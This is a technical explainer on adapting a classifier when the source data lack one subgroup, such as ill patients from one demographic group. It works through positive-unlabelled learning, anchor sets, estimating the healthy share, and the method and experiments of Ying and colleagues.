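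Medical models appear to use such shortcuts. Sharma examined PAPILA, a collection of eye photographs in which the healthy people are younger than those with glaucoma. Removing information about age and sex from three models' features lowered their AUC by 0.03 to 0.09. This drop alone does not prove a shortcut, because ageing and glaucoma change the same part of the eye, so removing information about age could also remove signs of glaucoma. Sharma therefore matched 79 glaucomatous eyes with healthy eyes from people of similar age. Among these pairs, removing the information no longer lowered AUC, which suggests that the models had been using age itself. The first hospital could not run this test for group A=1, because it has no ill A=1 patients to pair.

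In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) ran a related experiment on the CheXpert X-rays. They removed the demographic information that a simple classifier could read from pretrained features, which narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often a model classified patients with disease as healthy.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cautions that a model's ability to identify race does not show that it uses race to diagnose disease. The paper cites evidence that networks trained to diagnose chest X-rays encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, so any racial shortcut was probably minor. It also cites a finding that differences in diagnosis between racial groups tended to disappear after researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases. But those data included ill patients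 from the groups being compared, so race was at most a weak guide to the diagnosis. Race is much more useful for predicting the diagnosis when every source patient from one group is healthy.

### What strong pretrained features change

Many classifiers now start from a network already trained on a large, general collection of images. The analyst keeps that network's features and fits only a small model on top. Ying and colleagues compared features from the older ResNet-18 network and the newer ViT-16 network on bird photographs. The newer features generally improved every method, and they helped the two uncorrected or wrongly corrected baselines most.

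Ying and colleagues do not explain this result, but a small calculation suggests one reason. Suppose illness shifts a person's features by a distance d, and belonging to group A=1 shifts them by a distance b in a perpendicular direction. An ill A=1 patient is then at distance b from the typical ill A=0 patient and distance d from the typical healthy A=1 patient. A source model that does not use A will tend to give the patient the label of whichever is closer.

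With unit-variance clusters and equal source shares, the score at the centre of the missing subgroup is 97% when d = 3 and b = 1, close to the correct 99% for a target with four equal shares. When d = 1 and b = 3, the score is 2%, while the correct value is 62%. Features that emphasise the disease over the group can make unchanged transfer nearly harmless, provided that illness changes the features in the same way in both groups. Illness does not do so in the four-cluster example, so spreading those clusters further apart would leave the score at the missing centre at 1/3. Better features also do not help a model that receives A directly, because its source probability of disease is zero whenever A=1.

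Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved a more general result for simple classifiers on fixed features. A classifier can handle unseen combinations reliably, whichever combinations it was trained on, only if each property adds its own fixed shift to the features and the shifts for different properties are at right angles. With two binary properties, such as label and attribute, training on three of the four combinations is then enough. The proof does not account for random variation between images with the same properties.

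Current pretrained networks meet these conditions only in part. They scored 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the shifts add up perfectly, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline. Networks with higher scores also did better on unseen combinations. The test images showed shapes, objects and animals, so the results don't show whether a disease shifts the features of a scan equally in two demographic groups.

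In 2025 experiments by Uselis and colleagues, pretrained networks consistently did better on unseen combinations than a network trained from scratch, but they all improved further when the small model on top was trained on more combinations.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, found that pretraining can help a model cope with unfamiliar inputs but generally does not stop it from using misleading patterns in its later training data. This helps to explain why pretraining helps only partly when a subgroup is missing, since both problems are present. Ill A=1 patients are unfamiliar, and the model also learns from the source records that A=1 means healthy.

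Further training on the source data can strengthen the link between a demographic attribute and the classifier's score. Sharma continued to train RETFound, a network pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, on the PAPILA photographs. Its AUC for glaucoma did not change, but among people with healthy eyes, the link between age and the glaucoma score became nearly twice as strong.

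## When can the right predictions be recovered in principle?

Under conditional invariance, the features of healthy A=1 patients have the same distribution at both hospitals. If the analyst can work out what share of the second hospital's A=1 patients is healthy, subtracting their contribution leaves the distribution of the missing subgroup.

Ying and colleagues turn this idea into exact formulas in their Proposition 1. The formulas describe what is possible with unlimited data, when the analyst knows exactly how common each set of features is. Working from samples adds further error.

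### Subtracting the healthy patients

For group A=1, write h(x) for how common features x are among healthy patients, g(x) for how common they are among ill patients, and t(x) for how common they are among all A=1 patients in the target. If θ (theta) is the share of those target patients who are healthy, then

t(x) = θh(x) + (1 − θ)g(x).

The analyst can learn t(x) from the target, because it does not involve labels. The source supplies h(x), because conditional invariance makes it the same in both populations. Subtracting the healthy part leaves the ill part:

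(1 − θ)g(x) = t(x) − θh(x).

By Bayes' rule, the predictive probability of illness is the ill part divided by the whole:

P(Y=1 | x, A=1) = (1 − θ)g(x) ÷ t(x) = 1 − θh(x)/t(x).

The final expression does not contain g(x), so the analyst needs no labeled examples of ill A=1 patients. In the hospital example, θ is 350/500, or 0.7. The shadow appears on the scans of 10% of healthy A=1 patients and 19% of all A=1 patients in the target (95 of 500). For an A=1 patient with a shadow, the formula gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.10/0.19, or 63%, which matches the direct count of 60 ill patients out of 95.

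Ying and colleagues write the same result in a form that suits images better. Write π for the share of all records that come from the source. Then pool the A=1 patients from both hospitals, and write κ(x) for the probability that a pooled patient with features x comes from the source. The formula becomes

P(Y=1 | x, A=1) = 1 − (β₀₁/α₀₁) × (1 − π)/π × κ(x)/(1 − κ(x)).

The two hospitals supply 1,000 records each, so (1 − π)/π is 1. Of the 125 pooled A=1 patients with a shadow, 30 come from the source and 95 from the target, so κ(x)/(1 − κ(x)) is 30/95. Multiplying by 0.35/0.30 gives 0.37, and the probability is again 63%. An ordinary classifier trained to tell source patients from target patients can estimate κ(x), which is much easier for whole scans than estimating h(x) and t(x) separately.

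### Group A=0 and the overall prediction

For group A=0, Proposition 1 applies the odds correction to the source probability s₀(x):

P(Y=1 | x, A=0) = (β₁₀/α₁₀)s₀(x) ÷ [(β₁₀/α₁₀)s₀(x) + (β₀₀/α₀₀)(1 − s₀(x))].

This correction changes the predicted probability of illness for an A=0 patient with a shadow from 76% to 47%. It needs β₁₀ and β₀₀, which the analyst can work out from the features. The shadow appears in 80% of ill A=0 patients, 10% of healthy ones and 17% of all A=0 patients in the target. The overall rate is 17% only if 10% of A=0 patients are ill, which means 50 ill and 450 healthy patients. The calculation fails only if ill and healthy A=0 patients have the same distribution of features.

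If the classifier does not use a patient's group, the right prediction is the average of the two group-specific predictions, weighted by how likely someone with those features is to belong to each group. Of the 180 target patients with a shadow, 95 belong to group A=1 and 85 to group A=0. Averaging 63% and 47% with those weights gives 56%.

### Finding theta is positive-unlabelled learning

The second hospital does not know that θ is 0.7. Its A=0 patients don't help, because matching their features gives β₁₀ and β₀₀ but doesn't show how the other 500 patients divide into healthy and ill.

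Finding that division is a case of positive-unlabelled learning, in which an analyst has labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of that class and another. Researchers call the labelled class "positive", but here that class is the healthy A=1 patients. Finding θ is called mixture proportion estimation. According to Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, it also comes up in learning from mislabelled data and in detecting anomalies.

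Work on positive-unlabelled learning often takes the class share as known, as Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) point out in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*. Lemma 1 of Ying and colleagues likewise takes the missing subgroup's share, β₁₁, as given and shows that everything else then follows. If the second hospital learned from an outside survey that ill A=1 patients make up 15% of its patients, then β₀₁ would be 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 and θ would be 0.7. The lemma does not show that the hospital could learn the 15% from its own records.

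Without a further condition, the data can't determine the correct division of patients into healthy and ill. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives the general argument. Given any division that fits the data, we can count some of the healthy patients as ill. This makes the ill subgroup look more like the healthy one but leaves the total unchanged, so the new division fits just as well.

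The scans at the second hospital show 95 A=1 patients with a shadow and 405 without. Of these 500 patients, 350 are actually healthy and 150 are ill. But the counts would be the same if 450 were healthy, 45 of them with a shadow, and 50 were ill, all with a shadow. They would also be the same if all 500 were ill and 19% of them had a shadow.

### How an anchor set fixes theta

Ying and colleagues rely on what Ramaswamy and colleagues call the anchor set condition. An anchor set is a region of feature values that occurs in one class but never in the other. Here it would be a set of test results found in some healthy A=1 patients but in no ill A=1 patients.

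Every target patient in that region is healthy, so t(x) = θh(x) there, and the ratio t(x)/h(x) is θ. Outside the region, ill patients can only add to t(x), so the ratio is θ or higher. The analyst can therefore find θ by taking the smallest value of t(x)/h(x), without knowing where the anchor set is.

Suppose a blood test gives a low, mid or high reading, and 20% of the target's A=1 patients are ill. The analyst knows the "healthy" and "all target" columns below, but not the "ill" column.

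| Reading | Healthy A=1 | Ill A=1 | All target A=1 | Target ÷ healthy | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.60 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Mid | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.07 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

No ill patient has a low reading, so low readings form an anchor set. The smallest ratio is 0.48/0.60 = 0.8, which is the true share of healthy patients. Putting 0.8 into the formula gives the probabilities in the last column. The 0.8 share also recovers the unseen "ill" column. Subtracting the 800 healthy patients from 1,000 target patients leaves 200 ill ones, of whom 0 have a low reading, 80 a mid reading and 120 a high one, which gives the proportions 0, 0.4 and 0.6.

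An anchor set has to rule the disease out. A result that only ill patients have would identify some of them with certainty but would not show how many other ill patients had ordinary results.

### Without an anchor set, the estimate of illness is too low

Now suppose some ill patients do have low readings, so the proportions among the ill are 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. The target's proportions become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18. The smallest ratio is 0.51/0.60 = 0.85, so any θ up to 0.85 fits the data, and the illness rate could be anything from 15% to 100%.

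| Reading | Right probability (θ = 0.80) | If θ = 0.85 | If θ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 0% | 41% |
| Mid | 23% | 18% | 52% |
| High | 56% | 53% | 72% |

Standard methods return the largest θ that fits. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) adopts this convention because it makes the answer unique. In this problem, the largest θ corresponds to the explanation with the least illness, so the convention understates the probability of illness at every reading.

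The size of the error follows from a formula that appears in both *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023):

largest θ that fits = true θ + (1 − true θ) × smallest value of g(x)/h(x).

For the blood test, g(x)/h(x) is smallest at low readings, where it is 0.15/0.60, or one quarter. The estimated rate of illness is therefore a quarter too low, at 15% instead of 20%.

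The error is much larger if the shadow is the only feature the hospital can use. Among A=1 patients, 60% of the ill and 90% of the healthy have no shadow, so the smallest ratio is two thirds. The estimated illness rate is 10% instead of 30%. Patients with a shadow get a probability of 53% instead of 63%, and those without one get 0% instead of 22%. The 90 ill A=1 patients without a shadow would be no better off than under a source model that uses the attribute and gives everyone in the group a probability of zero.

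Even when θ is uncertain, its largest possible value gives a lower limit on the probability of illness. In the blood-test example, at least 53% of A=1 patients with a high reading are ill, whatever the true illness rate.

The order of patients within group A=1 does not depend on θ either. For every θ above zero, patients with a lower h(x)/t(x) are more likely to be ill. Blanchard and colleagues prove a matching result for mislabelled data, where ranking cases by the contaminated classes gives the same trade-offs between false alarms and missed cases as ranking them by the true classes. A hospital could therefore choose the 50 A=1 patients most likely to be ill for a follow-up test without knowing θ. It could not tell whether those patients needed the test more than patients in group A=0, because that comparison depends on the actual probabilities.

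### Features that overlap everywhere

The simulated data of Ying and colleagues consists of four bell-shaped clusters and has no strict anchor set. The healthy A=1 cluster lies along the third axis and the ill one along the fourth, so g(x)/h(x) equals e^(x₄ − x₃). This ratio can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, because a bell curve is above zero everywhere.

With unlimited data, θ is still unique. It is the value that t(x)/h(x) approaches, even though no patient has exactly that ratio. Researchers call this weaker condition irreducibility, which means that the unseen class is not a mixture containing the labelled class. Blanchard and colleagues note that two bell-shaped distributions with equal variances and different centres satisfy it.

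When data are limited, it matters which condition holds. Yao and colleagues explain that estimates of θ can approach the true value arbitrarily slowly under irreducibility alone, whereas an anchor set guarantees a minimum rate of improvement. The four-cluster design is fairly easy in this respect, because about 8% of healthy A=1 people lie where g(x)/h(x) is below 0.05. Treating that region as an anchor set would give a θ of about 0.515, close to the true value of 0.5.

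Irreducibility can fail if ill people vary more than healthy ones. For normal distributions with different means, *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the condition that the labelled class must vary at least as much as the unseen one. A disease with both mild and severe forms could easily violate this condition. Suppose a measurement has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in healthy people, and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in ill people. The ratio g(x)/h(x) never falls below 0.26, so an illness rate of 20% would be estimated as about 15%. If ill people had a mean of 4 instead, the lowest ratio would be 0.03 and the estimate would be just over 19%.

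### Is an anchor set realistic, and what can replace it?

Zhu and colleagues show that theta is unique if, for some feature values, the probability that a target A=1 patient is healthy reaches 1 or comes arbitrarily close to it. In other words, some combination of results has to rule the disease out. This is plausible for a disease that always shows on the scan, but not for one whose early stages look normal.

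Zhu and colleagues describe similar failures in other settings. A shop may have records of people who bought a product and want to know what share of a new population will buy it. The largest share consistent with the data is too high, because no set of facts about a customer makes a purchase certain. The same happens with under-reported health conditions, because even the people most likely to have the condition do not always report it.

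The hospital cannot check for an anchor set in its own data because, as Yao and colleagues point out, the condition concerns the unseen class, from which it has no sample. Evidence for an anchor set has to come from medical knowledge, such as studies of how often people like those in group A=1 have the disease despite a normal result. Adding features can help, because a blood test and a scan together may rule out a disease that neither rules out alone.

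A few labels from the target can replace the anchor set. Zhu and colleagues prove that knowing the true probability at a single feature value is enough to find θ. In the blood-test example without an anchor set, suppose the hospital tested enough A=1 patients with low readings to learn that 5.9% of them were ill. Then 94.1% are healthy, and θ is 0.941 × 0.51/0.60 = 0.80, the true value. The hospital needs labels for only this kind of patient, and their status may be easier to establish than that of other patients.

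Even a rough limit reduces the error. If doctors were sure that at least 3% of A=1 patients with low readings were ill, θ could be no higher than 0.97 × 0.85, or about 0.82, which is closer to the truth than 0.85. Another way to recover the missing subgroup is to make assumptions about how the effects of illness and group membership combine.

### If healthy patients look different at the second hospital

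The subtraction counts every difference between the target's A=1 patients and the source's healthy A=1 patients as illness. Suppose nobody in group A=1 at the second hospital is ill, but a new analyser gives slightly higher readings, so the proportions for healthy patients change from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

The smallest ratio is now 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, so the method infers that 17% of these healthy patients are ill. It assigns a 17% probability of illness to those with a mid reading and 58% to those with a high one. The imaginary ill patients have low, mid and high readings in the proportions 0, 0.3 and 0.7, similar to those of the truly ill patients in the first blood-test example.

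A change in the other direction can make the method underestimate the illness rate. Suppose 20% of the A=1 patients are ill and none of these has a low reading, but healthy patients at the second hospital have lower readings than those at the first, in the proportions 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The proportions in the target are then 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16. The smallest ratio is 0.93, so the method estimates an illness rate of about 7%.

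In either case, the analyst could not tell from the A=1 data that anything was wrong. h(x) and t(x) each add up to 1, so t(x) cannot be larger than h(x) everywhere. The smallest ratio t(x)/h(x) therefore always falls between 0 and 1, and the method always produces a possible illness rate.

*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) studies target data that contain a new class while the features of the known classes also change, as might happen when a new type of tumour appears in tissue slides from another region. The paper proves that, for any learning method, there are populations that satisfy an anchor condition and allow perfect classification, but on which the method is expected to get at least half of its predictions wrong.

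They also give a stricter sufficient condition. The new class must not overlap with the known ones, and every kind of known case in the target must also occur in the source. Suppose every ill A=1 patient had a very high reading that no healthy patient had. The share of very high readings in the target would then equal the illness rate, even if the healthy patients' readings shifted among low, mid and high. Routine tests rarely separate ill patients from healthy ones this cleanly, so in practice recovery usually depends on conditional invariance.

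### More labels, more groups or an unrecorded attribute

Recovery with a single anchor set also requires that the target records include the attribute and that only one combination of attribute and label is missing from the source.

If the second hospital did not record A, the analyst could not separate out the A=1 patients, and the target would be a mixture of three known subgroups and one unknown one. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) study such mixtures in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*. If each combination of label and attribute is treated as a class, open set label shift means that the feature distribution within each known class stays the same, the class proportions may change, and one new class may appear in the target. Positive-unlabelled learning is the case with only one known class, and Ying and colleagues reduce their problem to it by looking only at group A=1.

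With several known classes, a region that the new class avoids is no longer enough to make the solution unique. Garg and colleagues give an example with two known classes and five possible feature values, where two solutions match the data exactly. The new class makes up 40% of the target in one and 31% in the other. In both, the new class avoids a region where the two known classes can be told apart, but the region differs. Garg and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if every known class has a region to itself. For the second hospital, that would mean three anchor sets instead of one. The solution is also unique if the new class never overlaps with the known ones and no known class's feature distribution is a combination of the others'.

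More labels also require more assumptions. For nᵧ labels and nₐ groups with one combination missing, Ying and colleagues count (nᵧ − 2)nₐ + 1 anchor-set assumptions. If the labels were healthy, mildly ill and severely ill, two groups would need three. This count may be higher than necessary. Suppose only severely ill A=1 patients were missing. Group A=0 would have all three labels, so the analyst could find each label's share without an anchor set, provided that none of the three feature distributions was a combination of the others. In group A=1, the healthy and the mildly ill would each need a region of their own, so two anchor sets would be enough under the conditions of Garg and colleagues.

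With two labels, the formula gives one anchor set for any number of groups. A third or fourth demographic group adds no difficulty if the source contains both its healthy and its ill members. If the source lacked the ill members of two groups, the analyst would have to solve a separate positive-unlabelled problem for each group, with its own anchor set.

The COVID-19 data that combined infected adults with uninfected children lacked two subgroups, uninfected adults and infected children. In principle, the analyst could use infected adults as the labelled class for adults and uninfected children as the labelled class for children. This would require one finding that appears in some infected adults but no uninfected adults, and another that appears in some uninfected children but no infected children. Images of each labelled class would also have to look the same in the source and target data,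 which is hard to believe when the images came from different collections and models could tell such collections apart.

The target may also contain a group that the source lacks altogether. Ying and colleagues give the example of birds photographed against the sky when the source has only land and water backgrounds, and they leave this problem to future work. Their formula requires a labelled class to subtract, so it cannot be used in this case or with the all-male heart-failure dataset.

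## How are the corrected predictions computed, and how well do they work?

Ying and colleagues turn the formulas of Proposition 1 into a six-step procedure, Algorithm 1. It takes labelled source records and unlabelled target records that include the attribute, and it uses ordinary classifiers that a hospital could fit with standard software. But as printed, it does not explain how to get θ, the share of the A=1 group who are healthy, which the predictions for that group depend on.

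### Which classifiers, on which records

The first four steps fit the classifiers below. Each of them receives only the features X.

| Classifier | What it predicts | Training records | Number in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| s(x) | Illness | All source patients | 1,000 |
| s₀(x) | Illness | Source patients in group A=0 | 700 |
| τ(x) | Membership of group A=1 | All target patients | 1,000 |
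| κ(x) | Coming from the source rather than the target | A=1 patients from both hospitals | 800 |

Only the two baselines use s(x). The algorithm also fits a source version of τ(x), which the final formulas don't need.

None of these classifiers directly learns to recognize illness in group A=1. The method infers it indirectly from κ(x), where a low value leads to a high predicted probability of illness.

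The fifth step estimates the subgroup shares, and the sixth puts these and the earlier results into the formulas. If the final prediction must not depend on the recorded group, the method averages the two groups' predictions, using τ(x) to set the weights.

The A=1 formula uses κ(x) as a probability, so its values must be accurate, even if it already ranks patients correctly. If a strong penalty on large weights pulls κ(x) to the overall average of 37.5% (300/800) for every patient, the formula with the correct θ gives every A=1 patient a 30% probability of illness. That matches the illness rate for the group as a whole but doesn't distinguish its ill members from its healthy ones.

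### Matching distributions to find the A=0 shares

The source has both ill and healthy A=0 patients, so the analyst can mix the two in different proportions until the mixture resembles the second hospital's A=0 patients. Ying and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of how common a patient's features are among the second hospital's A=0 patients to how common they are in the mixture, averaged over those A=0 patients. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

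Only the mixture depends on the unknown shares, so the best share is the one that makes the target patients' features most likely. Estimating how common a whole scan is would be hard, but Bayes' rule lets the analyst use s₀(x) instead. Write b for the share of A=0 source patients who are ill, and q for the share of target patients who belong to group A=0. The estimate of β₁₀ is the value that maximises the average, over A=0 target patients, of

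log[β₁₀ × s₀(x)/b + (q − β₁₀) × (1 − s₀(x))/(1 − b)].

The ratio s₀(x)/b is the frequency of the features x among ill A=0 patients in the source, divided by their frequency among all A=0 patients there. In the hospital example, 80% of the ill patients and 30% of the whole group have a shadow, so the ratio for patients with a shadow is 2.67. The matching ratio for healthy patients is 0.33. Without a shadow, the ratios are 0.29 for ill patients and 1.29 for healthy ones. The second hospital has 85 A=0 patients with a shadow and 415 without, and with these counts the average peaks at β₁₀ = 0.05, the true share. Subtracting this from q gives β₀₀ = 0.45.

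Ying and colleagues also describe a simpler version that matches selected averages, such as the 17% shadow rate among A=0 target patients, instead of whole distributions. The result then depends on which averages the analyst picks, and they leave the best choice to future research.

### The number the algorithm does not supply

This matching uses only A=0 patients, so it yields only β₁₀ and β₀₀. The A=1 formula needs β₀₁, the share of target patients who are healthy and in group A=1. The analyst can't repeat the matching for A=1, because there are no known ill A=1 patients to put into the mixture.

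Algorithm 1 nevertheless lists all the target shares among its outputs. The published paper does not explain how Ying and colleagues estimated β₀₁ or link to any code. Their Lemma 1 treats β₁₁ as known. The first preprint, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025), assumed all the shares were known in its simulations. For the bird photographs, the published paper says only that the shares came from distribution matching.

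Anyone repeating the work therefore has to choose an estimator of θ and multiply its estimate by the share of target patients in group A=1. One starting point is the code Garg and colleagues released for open set label shift, a broader problem that includes this one.

### Estimating theta

If healthy patients are common enough in some region of feature values, the analyst can estimate θ by counting. **Best Bin Estimation**, which Garg and co-authors introduced in 2021, uses a classifier's score to find such a region. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses it and summarises the steps. For the hospital, they would be:

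1. Train a classifier to tell the source's healthy A=1 patients from the target's A=1 patients. κ(x) already does this.
2. Pick a threshold and find the share of target patients who score above it and the share of healthy source patients who do.
3. Divide the first share by the second, repeat for other thresholds, and take the smallest ratio as θ.

In the blood-test example with an anchor set, patients with low readings look most like the source's healthy patients. A threshold that admits only them gives a ratio of 0.48/0.60 = 0.80. Admitting mid readings as well gives 0.80/0.90 = 0.89, and admitting everyone gives 1. The smallest ratio, 0.80, is the true θ.

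Without an anchor set, θ is too high and the illness rate too low. A weak classifier has the same effect because it selects some ill patients at every threshold. Small samples tend to make the illness rate too high, because each ratio varies by chance and the smallest of many is likely to be one that chance has lowered. The two errors can partly cancel, but the data don't show by how much.

The chance error can be large. With 300 healthy source patients, 500 target patients and an anchor set that holds 60% of healthy patients, a 95% range for the low-reading ratio runs from about 0.7 to 0.9, so the estimated illness rate could fall between 10% and 30%. If the anchor set held only 5% of healthy patients, the ratio would depend on about 15 source patients and 20 target patients, and chance could easily move it from 0.8 to 0.5 or above 1. A sensible precaution is to ignore thresholds with few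 healthy source patients above them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues use **kernel embeddings**, which don't require thresholds on a score. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two records are, and averaging it over a population gives a summary of that population. For each candidate θ, the method subtracts θ times the healthy summary from the target summary and rescales the remainder. If θ is too high, the remainder can't describe any real population. In the blood-test example, a θ of 0.85 would leave a negative number of ill patients with low readings. The method measures the distance from the remainder to the nearest summary a real population could have, and picks the θ at which this distance starts to grow. With real samples the distance rises gradually, so the analyst has to decide how much growth counts as the start.

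A third approach scales the healthy distribution up or down until it best fits the target. Healthy patients alone cannot account for the whole target, so the best fit tends to overstate θ. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a correction by du Plessis and colleagues, which adds a penalty to exclude any θ that requires more healthy patients with some test result than there are patients with that result. One form of the correction can be solved directly and needs no estimate of how common each set of features is. The correction removes the error caused by the fitting method, but not the error caused by having no anchor set.

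*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) instead makes an assumption about how the two classes differ. It models the ratio of their feature distributions, g(x)/h(x) in the hospital's case, using a separate smooth effect for each feature. The paper shows when this structure determines the class share and how to measure the estimate's uncertainty. It also points out that Best Bin Estimation doesn't enforce the anchor set condition, which researchers invoke only afterwards to justify the result. Best Bin Estimation will therefore return an estimate for the hospital whether or not an anchor set exists.

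All of these calculations assume that the source's A=1 patients labelled healthy really are healthy. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) studies a more general problem in which both samples mix the two classes, as they would here if some source patients had an undiagnosed disease. If 5% of the A=1 patients labelled healthy were actually ill, the smallest ratio at the second hospital would be 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 even with a perfect anchor set, and the estimated illness rate would be 26% instead of 30%.

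### Estimates outside the range 0 to 1

Best Bin Estimation cannot return a θ above 1 if the analyst includes a threshold low enough to admit everyone, because that threshold gives a ratio of exactly 1. Matching averages, however, can give an impossible rate. If 8% of the target's A=0 patients had a shadow, fewer than the 10% expected among healthy patients, the calculation would put the illness rate at −3%. The Kullback–Leibler version avoids this if the analyst restricts β₁₀ to values between 0 and q. An estimate exactly at one of these limits may mean that the sample is small or that the features have changed between the hospitals.

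Individual A=1 predictions can be negative even when θ is reasonable. In the hospital example, the formula gives a negative probability of illness whenever κ(x) exceeds 46%. With exact values, κ(x) would never exceed 46%, but a fitted classifier's output can. If it outputs 55% for some patient, the formula gives −43%.

Ying and colleagues do not discuss such cases. The simplest fix is to replace negative values with zero before averaging the two groups' predictions. If the patient above had a 50% chance of belonging to either group and an A=0 prediction of 47%, the average would be 2% without the fix and 24% with it. The A=1 predictions should average 1 − θ over the target's A=1 patients. If replacing negative values changes that average substantially, the problem is in κ(x) or θ, and the replacement hides it without correcting it.

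### What the error bounds cover

Theorem 1 of Ying and colleagues limits the error in the two A=0 shares. With high probability, the total error is at most a constant times

r√(log n_T) + 1/√n_S + 1/√n_T,

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of A=0 patients in the source and the target, and r describes how far the classifier s₀(x) is from the true source probabilities. Quadrupling both samples halves the last two terms. The first term shrinks only if the classifier also improves fast enough.

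The theorem does not give the constant, so a hospital cannot use it to calculate a margin of error. A rough calculation with the shadow as the only feature gives a 95% range of about 20 to 80 ill A=0 patients at the second hospital, where the true number is 50. More informative features would narrow the range. The proof also assumes that neither A=0 share in the target is close to zero, a condition that the theorem's statement omits.

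Proposition 2 concerns a classifier trained on the source's A=0 patients, weighted to represent the target. In the hospital example, each ill patient would count as 0.35 of a patient and each healthy one as 1.26. This classifier's average loss on the target's A=0 patients exceeds that of the best classifier of the same type by at most the sum of three parts: one that grows with the classifier's flexibility, one proportional to the error in the shares, and one that shrinks as the samples grow. Algorithm 1 instead adjusts the output of s₀(x), so the bound does not directly cover its predictions.

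Both results are about group A=0, where the source has every combination. Ying and colleagues write that the results for group A=1 and for the overall prediction "are parallel and can be similarly developed". They do give a formula for a classifier's average loss in group A=1:

loss if every target A=1 patient were ill − θ × (loss if healthy A=1 patients were ill − their actual loss).

The source supplies the healthy patients for the second part. For a model that calls everyone in group A=1 healthy, with a loss of 1 for each mistake, the formula gives 1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0) = 0.3. This result correctly includes the 150 patients the model misses, whom reweighting leaves out. But the formula requires θ, and the proof of Theorem 1 works because the source has examples of both A=0 classes. The paper does not provide a matching proof for group A=1, which would need an anchor set or a substitute, and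 an error bound for whichever estimator supplies θ.

### Results on simulated data

In simulations with the four-cluster design, Ying and colleagues held one sample at 1,000 or 6,000 people, varied the other from 1,000 to 8,000, and ran each setting 100 times. They measured accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged people who are positive with the share of positive people who are flagged. The corrected predictions beat both baselines on both measures in every setting, and their accuracy rose as the samples grew.

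Both scores pool all four subgroups. One can use the formulas for this design to calculate how each subgroup contributes to the overall accuracy when every probability is exact and the classifier flags anyone whose probability is above one half.

| Share classified correctly | Corrected | Label-shift correction | Unchanged transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, either group | 70% | 73% | 88% |
| Ill, A=0 | 70% | 74% | 53% |
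| Ill, A=1 (missing) | 70% | 43% | 24% |
| Everyone in the target | 70% | 66% | 63% |

The correction improves overall accuracy by only 7 points over unchanged transfer, but it nearly triples the share of the missing subgroup that the classifier detects. It also raises the false-alarm rate among healthy people from 12% to 30%. A hospital would need to know both of these figures, which can't be worked out from overall accuracy.

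The preprint reported results for group A=1 separately, and the corrected predictions did better there too, but the uncorrected model was easy to beat in that group. With exact probabilities, the uncorrected model classifies everyone in the group as healthy, so it gets half of them right. The corrected formula for that group would get 76% right.

The preprint's simulations also computed the classifiers' probabilities from the known clusters instead of learning them from data, so they show that the formulas work when the analyst already knows every input. The results varied less with larger target samples. Ying and colleagues interpreted this as stability, but a larger test sample would reduce the variation anyway. The published version's simulations follow Algorithm 1, which makes them a better test of estimation, although the source of β₀₁ remains unclear.

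### Results on bird photographs

The second experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of 11,788 photographs. The label is whether the bird is a waterbird, and the background, water or land, serves as the demographic attribute. Ying and colleagues removed every waterbird on water from the source and split each of the other three combinations between source and target in varying proportions. A typical setting would have roughly the following numbers.

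| Combination | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,110 | 3,110 |
| Waterbird on land | 416 | 415 |
| Landbird on water | 2,034 | 871 |
| Waterbird on water (missing) | 0 | 1,832 |

Two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and ViT-16, turned each photograph into 512 numbers. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights then estimated the probabilities. The source received 30%, 50% or 70% of the landbirds on water. For the two land combinations, one proportion stayed at 50% while the other ranged from 10% to 90%. Each setting had 50 random repeats.

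The corrected predictions had the best accuracy and F1 score in most settings, with the clearest advantage when the source had 70% of the landbirds on water. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the extra information about water backgrounds. The target's composition may also have contributed. Moving landbirds on water into the source increases the missing subgroup's share of the target, from 25% to 29% when the other proportions are 50%, so the baselines' errors on that subgroup affect their scores more.

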